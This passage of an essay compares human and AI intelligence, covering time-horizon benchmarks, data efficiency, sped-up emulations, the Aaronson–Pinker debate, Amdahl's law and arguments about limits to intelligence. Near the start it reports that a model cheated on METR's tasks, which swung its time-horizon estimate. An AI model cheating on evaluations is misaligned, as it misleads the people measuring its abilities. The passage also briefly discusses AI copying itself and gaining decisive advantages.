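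The agents in that study are now very old, and METR has since had trouble measuring newer models. It estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026). When METR excluded the runs with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours, as R&D World reports. METR considered none of these numbers robust.

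A time horizon also says little about speed, because a model may finish an eleven-hour task in minutes.

More recent agents do make use of long working periods. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) analysed about 38,000 hours of agents working on 134 practical tasks. Average performance followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of time, rising slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelling off. Ten times as many hours can therefore improve performance a great deal in the middle of the curve but hardly at all near the top.

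Vals AI gives agents 24 hours and one H100 chip to write a program that compresses a file. The reference is NNCP, a compressor by the programmer Fabrice Bellard, which needs 1.2435 bits for each byte of the original. Claude Fable 5.2 got down to 1.2505, within 1% of Bellard's result, in a run that cost $443. Claude Opus 5.5 got down only to 1.3120, in a run that cost $455. Both had the same time limit and chip, so the difference comes from the models and how they used them.

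Bellard developed NNCP over several versions, without a 24-hour limit. An agent that nearly matches it in a day is therefore much faster than he was, though the agent had the advantage of starting after NNCP existed. Comparisons that gave people and the newest agents the same long deadline would be more informative than any of these.

### How much experience it takes

People's best-known advantage is that they learn from much less data. A child hears roughly 100 million words by the age of 13, according to an estimate used by the BabyLM Challenge, a contest for language models trained on small amounts of text. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or 11 trillion words, which is around 110,000 times as much. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 80,000 years to read it all.

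Children learn from more than words. If the optic nerve carries between 10⁷ and 10⁸ bits per second, a child who is awake for twelve hours a day receives 2×10¹⁵ to 2×10¹⁶ bits through it by age 13. Llama's training text comes to about 5×10¹⁴ bits, so by this count the child has had more data than the model. But children who are born blind also learn to speak and reason, so most of the visual data can't be necessary for either.

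Models also learn much more from their text than a child does from conversation. They can write in dozens of languages and explain contract law, which no thirteen-year-old can do. The fairest comparison would count only the text a model needs to learn what the child knows, and the ratio would then be smaller than 110,000.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse compared computation instead of words, and estimated that language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people. Any estimate like this depends on the computation used to train a model, the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, and an allowance for how much each has learned.

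Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a thirty-year-old's brain has performed about 10²⁴ operations. Training a leading model takes something like 10²⁶, which is only 100 times as many. There are two ways to get from 100 to 100,000:

- Use a lower figure for the brain. At 10¹² FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range of estimates, thirty years comes to 10²¹ operations, and the ratio is 100,000.
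- Count what models still can't do. If matching an adult at everything would take a training run a thousand times larger than today's, the ratio is again 100,000.

If the brain performs 10²¹ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, people would have used ten thousand times more computation than the model. The uncertainty about the brain's computation is large enough to reverse the conclusion.

Evolution complicates both comparisons. Hundreds of millions of years of natural selection produced a brain that is already organised at birth for seeing, moving and learning to speak. In Chollet's terms, people start with strong priors. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, which is too little for much detailed knowledge but could be enough for a very good learning algorithm. If we counted evolution's computation as part of our training, our learning would look like an inefficient use of computation.

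Better methods could also shrink the gap. If training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, models would make up a factor of 100,000 in six to seven years. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles from the first version of ARC. Training took an hour and a half on a single gaming graphics card, and the network beat many large language models trained on trillions of words. But it scored only 7% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

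The figures for words and computation also describe only how models learn during training. A trained model can learn a new game while playing it, and Astra did this in fewer moves than most people. So a model may apply its general abilities to something new very efficiently, even if it acquired them very inefficiently. Similarly, an experienced card player picks up a new card game faster than a child does.

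### Why the results don't add up to one verdict

Some of the least impressive results come from ordinary jobs. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete freelance projects from start to finish, in fields such as architecture, animation and video editing. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best system completed 2.5% of them in October 2025, and that the best in July 2026, Claude Fable 5, completed 16.1%.

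Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average when graded by the standards Epoch AI applies to people. AI had failed every task in an earlier attempt by one of Epoch AI's researchers.

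Within the same few months, AI systems settled problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations and failed at most of a set of paid jobs that freelancers do every week. A person who could solve those problems could almost certainly learn to do those jobs, but we can infer much less about a machine's other abilities from its success in mathematics.

Models that score higher on one test tend to score higher on others, which is why Ho and colleagues could place 179 models on a single scale. Newer models are usually better at nearly everything. But the scale was fitted to machines, and a person would have no sensible place on it. For example, if a graphic designer scores above every model at design and below every model at mathematics, the designer's average depends on how many questions of each kind the test contains.

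The human baselines also differ. ARC Prize tested its games on members of the public, Metaculus used professional forecasters, and the SDPO experiment compared models with a successful research paper. A model may be better at research than nearly everyone and still not match the paper. Good players may also beat a model that outperforms the median player at puzzle games.

A single score can also conceal uneven performance. A system that completes 90% of the steps in a job may be useless to a client if the missing 10% includes the final drawing. Solving 9% of 4,000 open problems, however, is a major achievement because each solution is valuable even if the other problems stay open. The freelance index counts only whole projects, while Epoch AI gives marks for parts of a task. This difference in scoring alone could explain some of the gap between 16.1% and 65%.

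## Would a mind a thousand times faster be vastly more intelligent?

To isolate what speed contributes, we can imagine a machine that thinks exactly as a particular person does, only much faster. Comparing people with today's models can't isolate it, because they differ in too many other ways. The imagined machine has a good algorithm from the start, so premise 2 is most likely to be true in this case.

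### The case for yes

Bostrom's version is an *emulation*, a program that imitates someone's brain closely enough to think as that person does. In the book passage that *On the potential of superfast minds* reproduces, an emulation running at 10,000 times the speed of a brain reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic works, since three seconds become about eight hours and four hours become four and a half years. If a friend dropped a teacup, the emulation could watch it sink towards the carpet for "several hours". (A cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall a metre, so an hour and a quarter is nearer the mark.)

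Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares arrive at the same factor in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start from the ten-million-fold gap between the speeds of transistors and neurons. If it takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence to do the work of one spike, the machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. It would also never need to sleep, and could make copies of itself and trade experiences with them. They think that much smaller advantages have been decisive in history, citing the Spanish conquistadors, though smallpox and local allies contributed much to the Spanish victories.

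The factor of 10,000 is an estimate of what physics allows, not of how fast any existing machine thinks. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* points out that a graphics chip does nothing useful in a single clock cycle. On Nvidia's A100, accessing the chip's fast memory takes about 30 cycles. A model that writes a hundred tokens a second spends ten milliseconds on each, or about ten million cycles at 1 GHz.

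The estimate also covers only the number of steps that must happen in order, not the total amount of work. If Carlsmith's central figure for the brain is right, a mind running 10,000 times as fast would need 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 10,000 H100 chips exchanging results fast enough to act as one machine. A thousandfold speed-up would take 1,000 chips. Large AI companies own far more chips than that, so the difficulty lies in the program and the connections between chips.

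Speed is only one of the advantages that digital minds could have. Genewein and colleagues list six, all of which grow as computers improve:

- An AI can take in and put out information much faster than a person. Today's models can read several books in seconds.
- More hardware can speed up a single line of thought or let an AI follow many at once.
- An AI can have a far larger working memory, and can memorise large parts of the internet.
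- It can move to a better computer, perhaps even while running, or spread itself over several.
- Its operators can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned. They can also back it up, pause it and restart it.
- Copies can share what they learn. If they are identical, they can even pool the adjustments that training makes to their parameters.

The last two have no real human equivalent. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, notes that a person needs two or three decades of upbringing and education before doing productive work, and that raising a child in the United States cost more than $200,000. Copying a digital mind would cost only the hardware to run it. An operator could copy an emulation while it was rested and motivated, and replace each copy with a fresh one when it tired. If a thousand copies each spent a day on a different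 problem and then shared everything they learned, each would end the day with almost three years of experience.

Sharing experience has limits, because a record of what someone else did may not be enough to learn to make decisions oneself. Genewein and colleagues also describe the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that slow communication has benefited people. Because we can exchange so little information, we have to form rich models of the world and of each other, and communicate in abstractions. A machine that could send everything might never learn to do this. But AI models trained on human writing seem to pick up at least some human abstractions.

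A mind sped up a thousand times can do the work of a thousand copies by doing each copy's share in turn, but the copies can't always match its speed, because some steps can't begin until others are finished. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, but ten people searching at once would find it only a bit faster than one.

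### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

In 2022, Pinker argued that "general intelligence" was a meaningless concept and that there would never be an all-powerful superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets". In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence. His example was an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. After a year, it would have had all the thoughts Einstein would have had in a thousand years at his peak.

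Aaronson then added a sped-up von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, who could interact with thousands of copies of themselves. Such AIs would quickly become the "predominant intellectual force on earth", which seemed to him enough to call them superintelligent. He only wanted to show that something worth calling superintelligence is possible if thinking is a kind of computation. He didn't expect anyone to build AI by copying brains.

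Pinker replied that Einstein was brilliant at some things and not at others. In the early 1950s Einstein said that only a world government could prevent humanity from destroying itself, and Pinker doubted that we would call a system superintelligent for giving such advice in seconds instead of years. Pinker then made two points about science:

- The number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching through them a thousand times faster would make almost no difference. Scientists succeed by looking in the tiny part of the space where the true theory is likely to be, which depends on the quality of their thinking.
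- Theories need evidence from particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials, and these produce data at their own pace. "Speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold."

Aaronson called the first point a "switcheroo". The imaginary AI was a simulation of Einstein, so it was already as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts through the space of theories before Aaronson sped it up. He could have imagined an AI with even better shortcuts, but such an AI might be impossible, whereas Einstein can be simulated if any brain can.

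Aaronson is right about this, because Pinker's objection applies to a fast but blind search, and Einstein's search wasn't blind. But Aaronson's reply shows only that a fast Einstein would soon repeat the real Einstein's discoveries. He acknowledged that Einstein might not have discovered much more in a thousand years at his peak, even with all of modern knowledge, but he thought this "a radical, non-obvious position".

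The computer scientist Ernest Davis imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution. This scientist would probably have produced thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthroughs. So speed wasn't what made Einstein special, and Davis saw no reason to be confident that more speed would have given us much more of whatever did.

### Would Einstein have run out of ideas?

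*Einstein-Years*, a physicist's blog post about the debate, notes that Einstein spent decades of his 76 years on a unified theory of physics and, as far as the physicist knows, made no useful progress. The physicist attributes this to Einstein's interests rather than his age. Einstein had the right background, temperament and interests for the problems of 1905 to 1915, but the same interests later led him to a theory that was never going to work. Given a thousand years, even the greatest genius would probably run out of useful ideas.

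One life is weak evidence, and physicists discovered much of what a unified theory has to explain only after Einstein died. A lack of data would hold back a sped-up Einstein even more, because he would do a thousand years of thinking for every year of new experimental results.

The physicist still thinks Aaronson's argument works with a small change. A century of work by many physicists produced the Standard Model, the current theory of fundamental particles, which Einstein wouldn't have produced alone even with a century to work. An AI that simulated a whole community of scientists, with new geniuses appearing over the years, wouldn't depend on one person's interests. Simulating a community would take far more computation, but the argument only needs it to be possible.

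One participant in the debate compared ideas to diamonds, most of which are in a rock called kimberlite that is found in only a few places. A robot that digs a thousand times faster than a miner would be very valuable in a kimberlite deposit but would find no diamonds in Vermont. On this view, Einstein was digging in the right place for only about ten years of his life.

The analogy is good, but it can also support Aaronson. Suppose two equally skilled prospectors travel 20 miles a day, one starting 100 miles from a deposit and the other 3,000. The first arrives in five days and the second in five months. At a thousand times the speed, even the second would arrive in under four hours, and could check many other places if that one was empty. Speed makes up for a bad starting point as long as the prospector is willing to give up and move on, which Einstein, by the physicist's account, was not.

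### What a thousandfold speed-up does for a search

We can use arithmetic to test Pinker's claim about exponential problems. The table shows the largest problem a computer can solve in an hour at a million steps per second, and the largest it can solve at a thousand times that speed.

| Steps needed for a problem of size n | Largest n in an hour | Largest n at 1,000 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
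| n | 3.6 billion | 3.6 trillion |
| n² | 60,000 | 1.9 million |
| n³ | 1,532 | 15,326 |
| 2ⁿ | 31 | 41 |
| n! (1 × 2 × 3 × … × n) | 12 | 15 |

In the n³ row, the faster computer can handle problems ten times as large. In the 2ⁿ row, it can handle only ten more items, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. OpenDSA's textbook *CS2 Software Design & Data Structures* stresses that the extra speed adds a fixed amount to the problem size instead of multiplying it. A computer ten times as fast can handle about three more items, whether the old limit was 13 or 1,000.

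Larger exponential problems are impractical to solve at either speed. UBC's *Computer Science CS211* reproduces a table by the computer scientists Michael Garey and David Johnson in which a 2ⁿ problem takes one second for n = 20, 12.7 days for n = 40 and 366 centuries for n = 60. A thousandfold speed-up would cut the last figure to 37 years. The table's n! row applies to finding the shortest route through n cities by trying every order. Princeton's *6.6 Intractability* calculates that for 1,000 cities, a supercomputer for every electron in the universe, all running for the universe's lifetime, would barely help.

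A commenter on Aaronson's post objected that a thousandfold speed-up would make the search a thousand times faster. That is true, but it doesn't contradict Pinker, because a search that would have taken 10³⁰ years would still take 10²⁷, which is too long for anyone to see the result.

Pinker is right about blind search, and Aaronson is right that Einstein didn't search blindly. Settling their disagreement requires knowing how much harder each discovery is than the last, even for someone with Einstein's shortcuts. Suppose a physicist with a forty-year career needs one year to make a first discovery and twice as long for each discovery after that. Five discoveries take 31 years, which leaves too little time for a sixth. A physicist who thinks a thousand times faster has 40,000 years of thinking time and makes fifteen discoveries. But if every discovery takes eight years, the ordinary physicist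 again makes five, and the fast one makes 5,000.

The same speed-up therefore yields either three times as many discoveries or a thousand times as many. Even making fifteen discoveries instead of five might be a great achievement, since an ordinary physicist would not live long enough to make the last ten. Nobody knows which pattern physics follows, and the answer may well be somewhere in between.

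Better algorithms can also change how fast the difficulty grows. The exponential time hypothesis was that satisfiability problems, such as the dinner guest example, take exponential time in the worst case (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted it for problems in which each condition involves at most three statements. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input. OpenAI's model independently refuted the hypothesis at about the same time.

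In 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾, the exponent grows more slowly than n. Suppose an algorithm takes 2 to the power of √n steps. If a computer can handle at most 10,000 statements, one a thousand times faster can handle about 12,100. With an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps, the faster computer could handle only about ten more statements. A better algorithm can therefore make extra speed more useful.

The discovery may have no practical effect, however. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ statements and conditions, far more than any computer could store. The discovery shows that a problem can be easier in principle than most experts believed, but it gives a fast Einstein no new shortcuts for problems of a realistic size.

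### Waiting for the rest of the world

Pinker's point about experiments also has a standard formula, *Amdahl's law*. In Sotala's statement of it, f is the share of a program's work that many processors can divide among themselves, and n is the number of processors. The same formula works for a person or a research project if f is the share of the work that gets faster and n is how much faster it gets:

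total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Suppose a research project takes a hundred days, of which ninety are spent thinking and ten waiting for a laboratory. If the thinking becomes a thousand times faster, it takes about two hours, but the laboratory still takes ten days. The whole project is then 9.9 times faster, and no further increase in thinking speed could make it more than 10 times faster. If thinking took up 99% of the original time, the project would be 91 times faster, and at 99.9% it would be 500 times faster.

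Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they describe a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel time to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster. They argue that this comparison is too pessimistic for science, because a scientist who thinks more can manage with fewer or faster experiments. Sometimes the existing data contain the answer. A fast thinker can also replace one slow test with many quick, unreliable ones, or combine several tests and separate the results afterwards. Sometimes it can skip the test by building a device that works whichever theory is true.

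People already do some of this. Software engineers try things out constantly because each attempt takes little time, while the designers of space probes plan for years and fit in as many instruments as they can. Astronomers tested the prediction about starlight from Einstein's general relativity during an eclipse in 1919, but the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares think that careful thinkers could have accepted it on that evidence before the eclipse. A commenter on Aaronson's post similarly argued that the physics behind special relativity was in place by 1862, 43 years before Einstein's paper, so a fast enough thinker could have found it then. That is easier to see in hindsight, but it suggests that for part of that time physicists lacked ideas rather than data.

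Yudkowsky and Soares's other main example is less convincing. Scientists expected the Human Genome Project to take fifteen years, and it finished two years early, with most of the work done in the last two years. They present this as what happens when intelligent people keep working on bottlenecks. But overall, the project went only about 15% faster than planned.

How much an AI can avoid waiting depends on the field. A clinical trial that asks how many patients are alive after five years takes five years, unless someone finds an earlier sign that predicts survival reliably. Mathematicians don't have to wait for anything. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI announced on 8 September that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. This had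 been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI said its effort had begun only a week earlier. (There was a dispute about unpublished research by outside mathematicians, so a week may understate the total work behind the proof.)

### When AI can do most of the research

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part of the work always stays the same. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a more flexible model of AI research, in which research consists of many tasks and AI can do only some of them. Even with unlimited computation for the AI's tasks, research capacity can't exceed:

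L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

- L is the number of human researchers, which is also the research capacity without AI.
- α is the share of research tasks that AI can do.
- σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. At σ = 0 it doesn't help at all, just as a car factory can't use extra wheels to make up for missing engines. Higher values mean that it helps more.

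Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks, so α = 0.9. All the human researchers can then move to the remaining 10%, and each of those tasks gets ten times as much human work. If σ = 0, total output depends entirely on the scarcest kind of work, so the limit is 10 times L, the same as in Amdahl's law. If σ = 0.5, the unlimited AI work on the other tasks partly makes up for the shortage, and the limit rises to 100 times L. Tadepalli's baseline value for σ is 0.61.

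| Share of tasks that AI can do (α) | Limit at σ = 0 | Limit at σ = 0.5 | Limit at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 × L | 4 × L | 6 × L |
| 90% | 10 × L | 100 × L | 370 × L |
| 99% | 100 × L | 10,000 × L | 130,000 × L |

These limits are very sensitive to σ, which is hard to measure. Two people who agree that AI will do 99% of research tasks could still calculate limits that differ by a factor of more than a thousand if they assume different values of σ.

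In the model, extra speed also eventually stops helping much. Suppose α = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and the AI does as much work as a thousand times the human staff could. Research capacity is then about 93 times L, close to its limit of 100 times L. Making the AI another thousand times faster adds only 8%. But if the AI learns to do 99% of the tasks instead of 90%, with no gain in speed, capacity rises tenfold.

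Speed could still be important for AI research today. Tadepalli estimates that AI is probably learning new research tasks quickly enough to support a self-sustaining acceleration without more hardware or human researchers. The more likely obstacle is that AI won't become more efficient quickly enough at the tasks it can already do. The acceleration occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, so whether it will happen is very uncertain. The model also leaves out the computation needed for training and experiments, which could be another bottleneck.

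### A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion

Some people argue that fast minds would soon make themselves even faster. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes Yudkowsky's early version of this argument. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of research. Once AIs do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, their speed would become infinite after four years.

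Physical bottlenecks slow this growth. If each new generation of computers also takes six months to manufacture, however fast the designers think, speed doubles only twelve times in the first ten years. It rises about 4,000-fold instead of becoming infinite, which is still far more than the 32-fold gain from doubling every two years.

Hutter calls a rapid increase in computational resources a *speed explosion* and distinguishes it from an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid increase in intelligence far beyond the human level. To explain the difference, he imagines a society of AIs living in a virtual world.

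If the extra computation speeds up the AIs and their virtual surroundings equally, the AIs notice no change within their world. Their thoughts and their clocks stay in step, so they need as many virtual days as before to solve a problem. If they look out at the physical world, they see it slow down, and the people there seem slower but no less intelligent.

To people outside, by contrast, the AIs get faster and faster. For a while, observers can record events and replay them in slow motion, but eventually they can't keep up. Hutter adds that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so an efficient society of AIs might look like noise to outsiders. A speed explosion could happen without anyone, inside or outside, seeing intelligence increase.

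The result is different if an AI becomes faster and its surroundings don't. It has more time to think about each thing it sees, which should lead to better decisions, but Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can get out of a fixed amount of information. A doctor with a blurred scan can consider more possible diagnoses in an hour than in a minute, but at some point only a better scan will help.

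More time also helps only if the AI's algorithm can use it. Some algorithms keep improving with more computation, while others stop improving before they reach the best answer. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the computer scientist Toby Walsh's argument that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however much we speed up its thinking. Hutter similarly remarks that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not faster. This doesn't contradict Bostrom's thought experiment about the poodles, because they produced works of genius by carrying out the steps of someone else's program, while Walsh's dog has only its own way of thinking.

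The task may also limit how well anyone can do. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and after that more speed or intelligence doesn't improve the result. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take so much computation that in practice players will always have room to improve. Hutter thinks the real world is much richer than chess and doubts that people are near the upper limit of intelligence, though he can't rule it out.

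### More intelligent or more effective?

Suppose two translators produce equally good translations, but one translates three pages a day and the other three thousand. A publisher would much rather hire the faster one, who would get much more done in a year. But a reader comparing a page by each couldn't tell which was which, and wouldn't call one translator more intelligent.

Aaronson and Pinker were partly arguing about different things. Aaronson judged the fast Einstein by what it would do to the world, and Pinker asked whether its thinking would be any better. If superintelligence means having an enormous intellectual effect per calendar year, a community of thousands of sped-up scientists would almost certainly qualify. If it means doing things that people couldn't do even with much more time, speed alone isn't enough, and we would have to ask whether better kinds of thinking exist.

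Speed and intelligence are hard to separate when there is a deadline. If a fast translator and a slow one each have a day to translate a difficult poem, the fast one can write a thousand drafts and choose the best, so readers would see a difference in quality. In chess, a thousand times as long to think amounts to ten doublings of thinking time. If each doubling adds 30 to 70 rating points, as one estimate for chess programs suggests, the player gains 300 to 700 points. Against an otherwise equal opponent, that would raise the expected score from 50% to between 85% and 98%. This is a large gain, but a player who doesn't understand some kinds of position may keep misjudging them even with the extra time.

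A mind's impact also depends on things besides thinking. Sotala distinguishes intelligence from *optimization power*, a mind's ability to achieve its goals, which depends partly on its allies and resources. Two equally intelligent minds can differ enormously in how much they achieve if one owns a factory and the other can only send messages. Extra time to think could help the second mind acquire a factory, but it would still have to wait for people to reply.

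For anyone competing with a fast mind, how much work it gets done may matter more than how intelligent it is. Sotala calculates that a mind only 10% faster than a rival with the same skills and resources would gain more than a month of extra work every year, which would let it outcompete that rival. A mind a thousand times faster would gain 999 years of extra work every year.

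## Is there anything above human intelligence besides more speed and memory?

Speeding up Einstein's mind would not change the quality of his thinking. A quality superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, would have to do thinking that people in practice can't do at all, and some serious thinkers doubt that any such thinking exists. If they are right, machines could surpass us only in speed and memory, both of which we can buy.

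The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, made the best-known case for this in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch's argument goes roughly like this:

1. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper is universal in this sense.
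2. People are also *universal explainers*, able to find and understand an explanation of anything that has one.
3. So if another mind understands something that we don't, it must have more speed or memory.
4. We can add speed and memory to ourselves with computers, as we have long done with pencil and paper.
5. So no machine could understand something that would stay beyond us for ever.

Deutsch rejects the idea that a superhuman mind could have a further quality that no amount of automation would give us. He thinks this amounts to claiming that the world is inexplicable, which he considers an appeal to the supernatural. He guesses that every true AI would be a person, a general-purpose explainer like us.

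### The theorem and the conjecture

Step 1 relies on Turing's 1936 theorem that a single machine can imitate any other computing machine, given a description of that machine and unlimited time and memory. Step 2 is a conjecture that doesn't follow from the theorem. A laptop is a universal computer (apart from its finite memory), but it can't explain anything until someone gives it a program that can. Bostrom's poodles could also run any program, but that doesn't make them universal explainers.

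To apply the theorem to minds, we also have to assume that a computer could imitate whatever a mind does. Genewein and colleagues describe the broader assumption, that a computer could imitate any physical process, as widely accepted but disputed by some. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer can reproduce.

The best evidence for step 2 is what people have already explained. Human brains evolved for foraging, and brains of the same design worked out quantum theory. In the essay *Creative Blocks*, Deutsch argues that this ability to explain is different in kind from anything apes have, so the information that produces it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. A commenter objected that intelligence might need four ingredients, A, B, C and D, of which chimpanzees lack only D. The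 genetic difference would then be small, but D would be useless without the other three. By the same reasoning, people could lack a fifth ingredient, E.

We can't check step 2 by introspection either, because anyone who tries to list ideas that no human could ever have will find none, whether or not such ideas exist.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, defended a related view with a different kind of universality. He asked whether a learner can reach a level of ability from which it can go on improving itself without limit, and he considered three objections. Chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build a chimp-level AI. AI programs designed to extend their own abilities had always stalled. Every learner also needs a bias towards some kinds of pattern, and a stronger bias makes it learn faster but about fewer things.

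The example of the scientific community persuaded Hall most. Individual scientists forget things, get stuck in their ways and die. The community keeps records and replaces its members, and when an accepted theory blocks progress, a maverick eventually tries something else. Hall could see no upper bound on what science can learn in the long run. He concluded that machines may be faster and store more, but "will differ quantitatively and not qualitatively". He compared such minds to a large animal that eats in huge gulps and a small one that, given time, could have eaten all the same food.

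Hall's paper fits this conclusion badly. He suspected that the average person falls just short of universality, and he mentioned the common view that Newton and Einstein saw things that ordinary people couldn't have seen, no matter how long they took. If that is true, people differ in something besides speed, and nobody has shown that the differences stop at Einstein. A few centuries of science are also a short record for inferring that there is no limit.

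### Running a program by hand

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules and passes out excellent answers. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

Relying on step 1 alone is a problem even if we don't go that far. The room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person inside still doesn't. If you carried out the program of a superhuman physicist with pencil and paper, your pages of working might contain a brilliant theory that you couldn't follow.

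Deutsch doesn't claim otherwise, since he treats universal computation and universal explanation as separate properties. A person who produced the pages could also study them, but the argument then depends entirely on the conjecture that the person would eventually understand them.

He could also suggest connecting the extra hardware to our brains so closely that it became part of us. The resulting mind might well understand the theory. But a child who grows up to be a physicist also comes to understand quantum theory, and the physicist still couldn't go back and explain it to the child.

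A more practical problem with doing the work by hand is the time it takes. Kimi K3 needs about 2×10¹¹ operations to write one token. A person doing one operation per second, without sleeping, would take more than 6,000 years to write the same token. Mistakes are easier to deal with. Someone who gets 5% of the steps wrong at random can do each step three times and take the majority answer, which cuts the error rate to 0.7% but triples the time to 19,000 years.

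A computer solves this problem, as Deutsch says, but somebody has to choose the program. A monkey that wanted bananas would have no idea how to use the world's fastest computer to get them. People are far better at choosing programs, but we don't always find the right one. Searching blindly is hopeless, because a computer trying 10¹⁵ programs a second would need 40 million years just to try every 100-bit program.

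So there is something besides speed and memory, namely the ability to find good methods. This can have a very different effect from speed.

A detective who reads twice as fast gets through the badly sorted phone book in 14 hours instead of 28, and further gains in speed shorten the job in proportion. A book sorted by number cuts the job to a minute or two.

The same thing happens with much harder problems. One is to seat 100 wedding guests at two tables so that as many quarrelling pairs as possible are separated. There are about 6×10²⁹ ways to do it, and a computer checking a billion per second would need 20 trillion years. Seating people at random separates half of the quarrelling pairs on average. In 1995 the mathematicians Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a fast method that, on average, separates at least 87% as many pairs as the best possible arrangement does. This gave anyone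 who needed a guarantee of, say, 85% an easy way to get it, where no practical way had been known.

Someone who saw only the results might not be able to tell a better method from an enormous speed-up. But calling a quality superintelligence "just" faster is misleading, because it would be faster by very different amounts on different problems, and no single increase in hardware could match it on all of them.

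Deutsch can accept all this, since people found both of these methods and anyone can learn them. He claims that we could also learn any method a machine discovered, and nobody has produced a counterexample. But learning a method could take longer than a human life. Reading the AI's explanation of the Riemann hypothesis proof would take about four years of full-time work. One a hundred times longer would take four centuries, so no human would ever understand it, even though it would still be within human reach in Deutsch's sense.

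### Is intelligence like a tower or a ball?

Chollet reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument. In a 2017 essay, he argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion because intelligence is always specialised for some kind of problem and our environment limits us more than our brains do. In 2019, he defined intelligence as the efficiency of acquiring new skills. Efficiency is a ratio that can have a maximum, whereas height or weight need not have one.

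In a later post, which Towell quotes and criticises in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet calls it a misconception to see intelligence as an unbounded quantity, like height. His example is the phrase "Future AI will have 10,000 IQ", a figure Masayoshi Son also used. Chollet considers intelligence a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, since a ball that is already quite round can't get much rounder.

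According to Towell, Chollet thinks human intelligence is already close to the optimum. Machines would have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but Chollet says people can get most of these advantages from external tools.

The game of twenty questions shows how such a bound could work. If I am thinking of one of a million objects, each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities, so a perfect player needs about twenty questions. Someone who needs 22 is already nearly perfect. A player with a brain a million times faster would ask the questions sooner but would still need about twenty.

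Chollet is right that any fixed amount of evidence supports only so much inference, and that a better mind can't get past that limit. His claim that people are anywhere near the limit is doubtful.

Towell's main evidence for Chollet's side is that people score about 85% on the ARC puzzles after seeing only a few examples, while AI systems scored much lower. That was a good argument until 2026, when GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than most people, so most people can't be at the optimum in these games. Chollet could reply that Astra began with far more relevant knowledge, and his formula penalizes prior knowledge.

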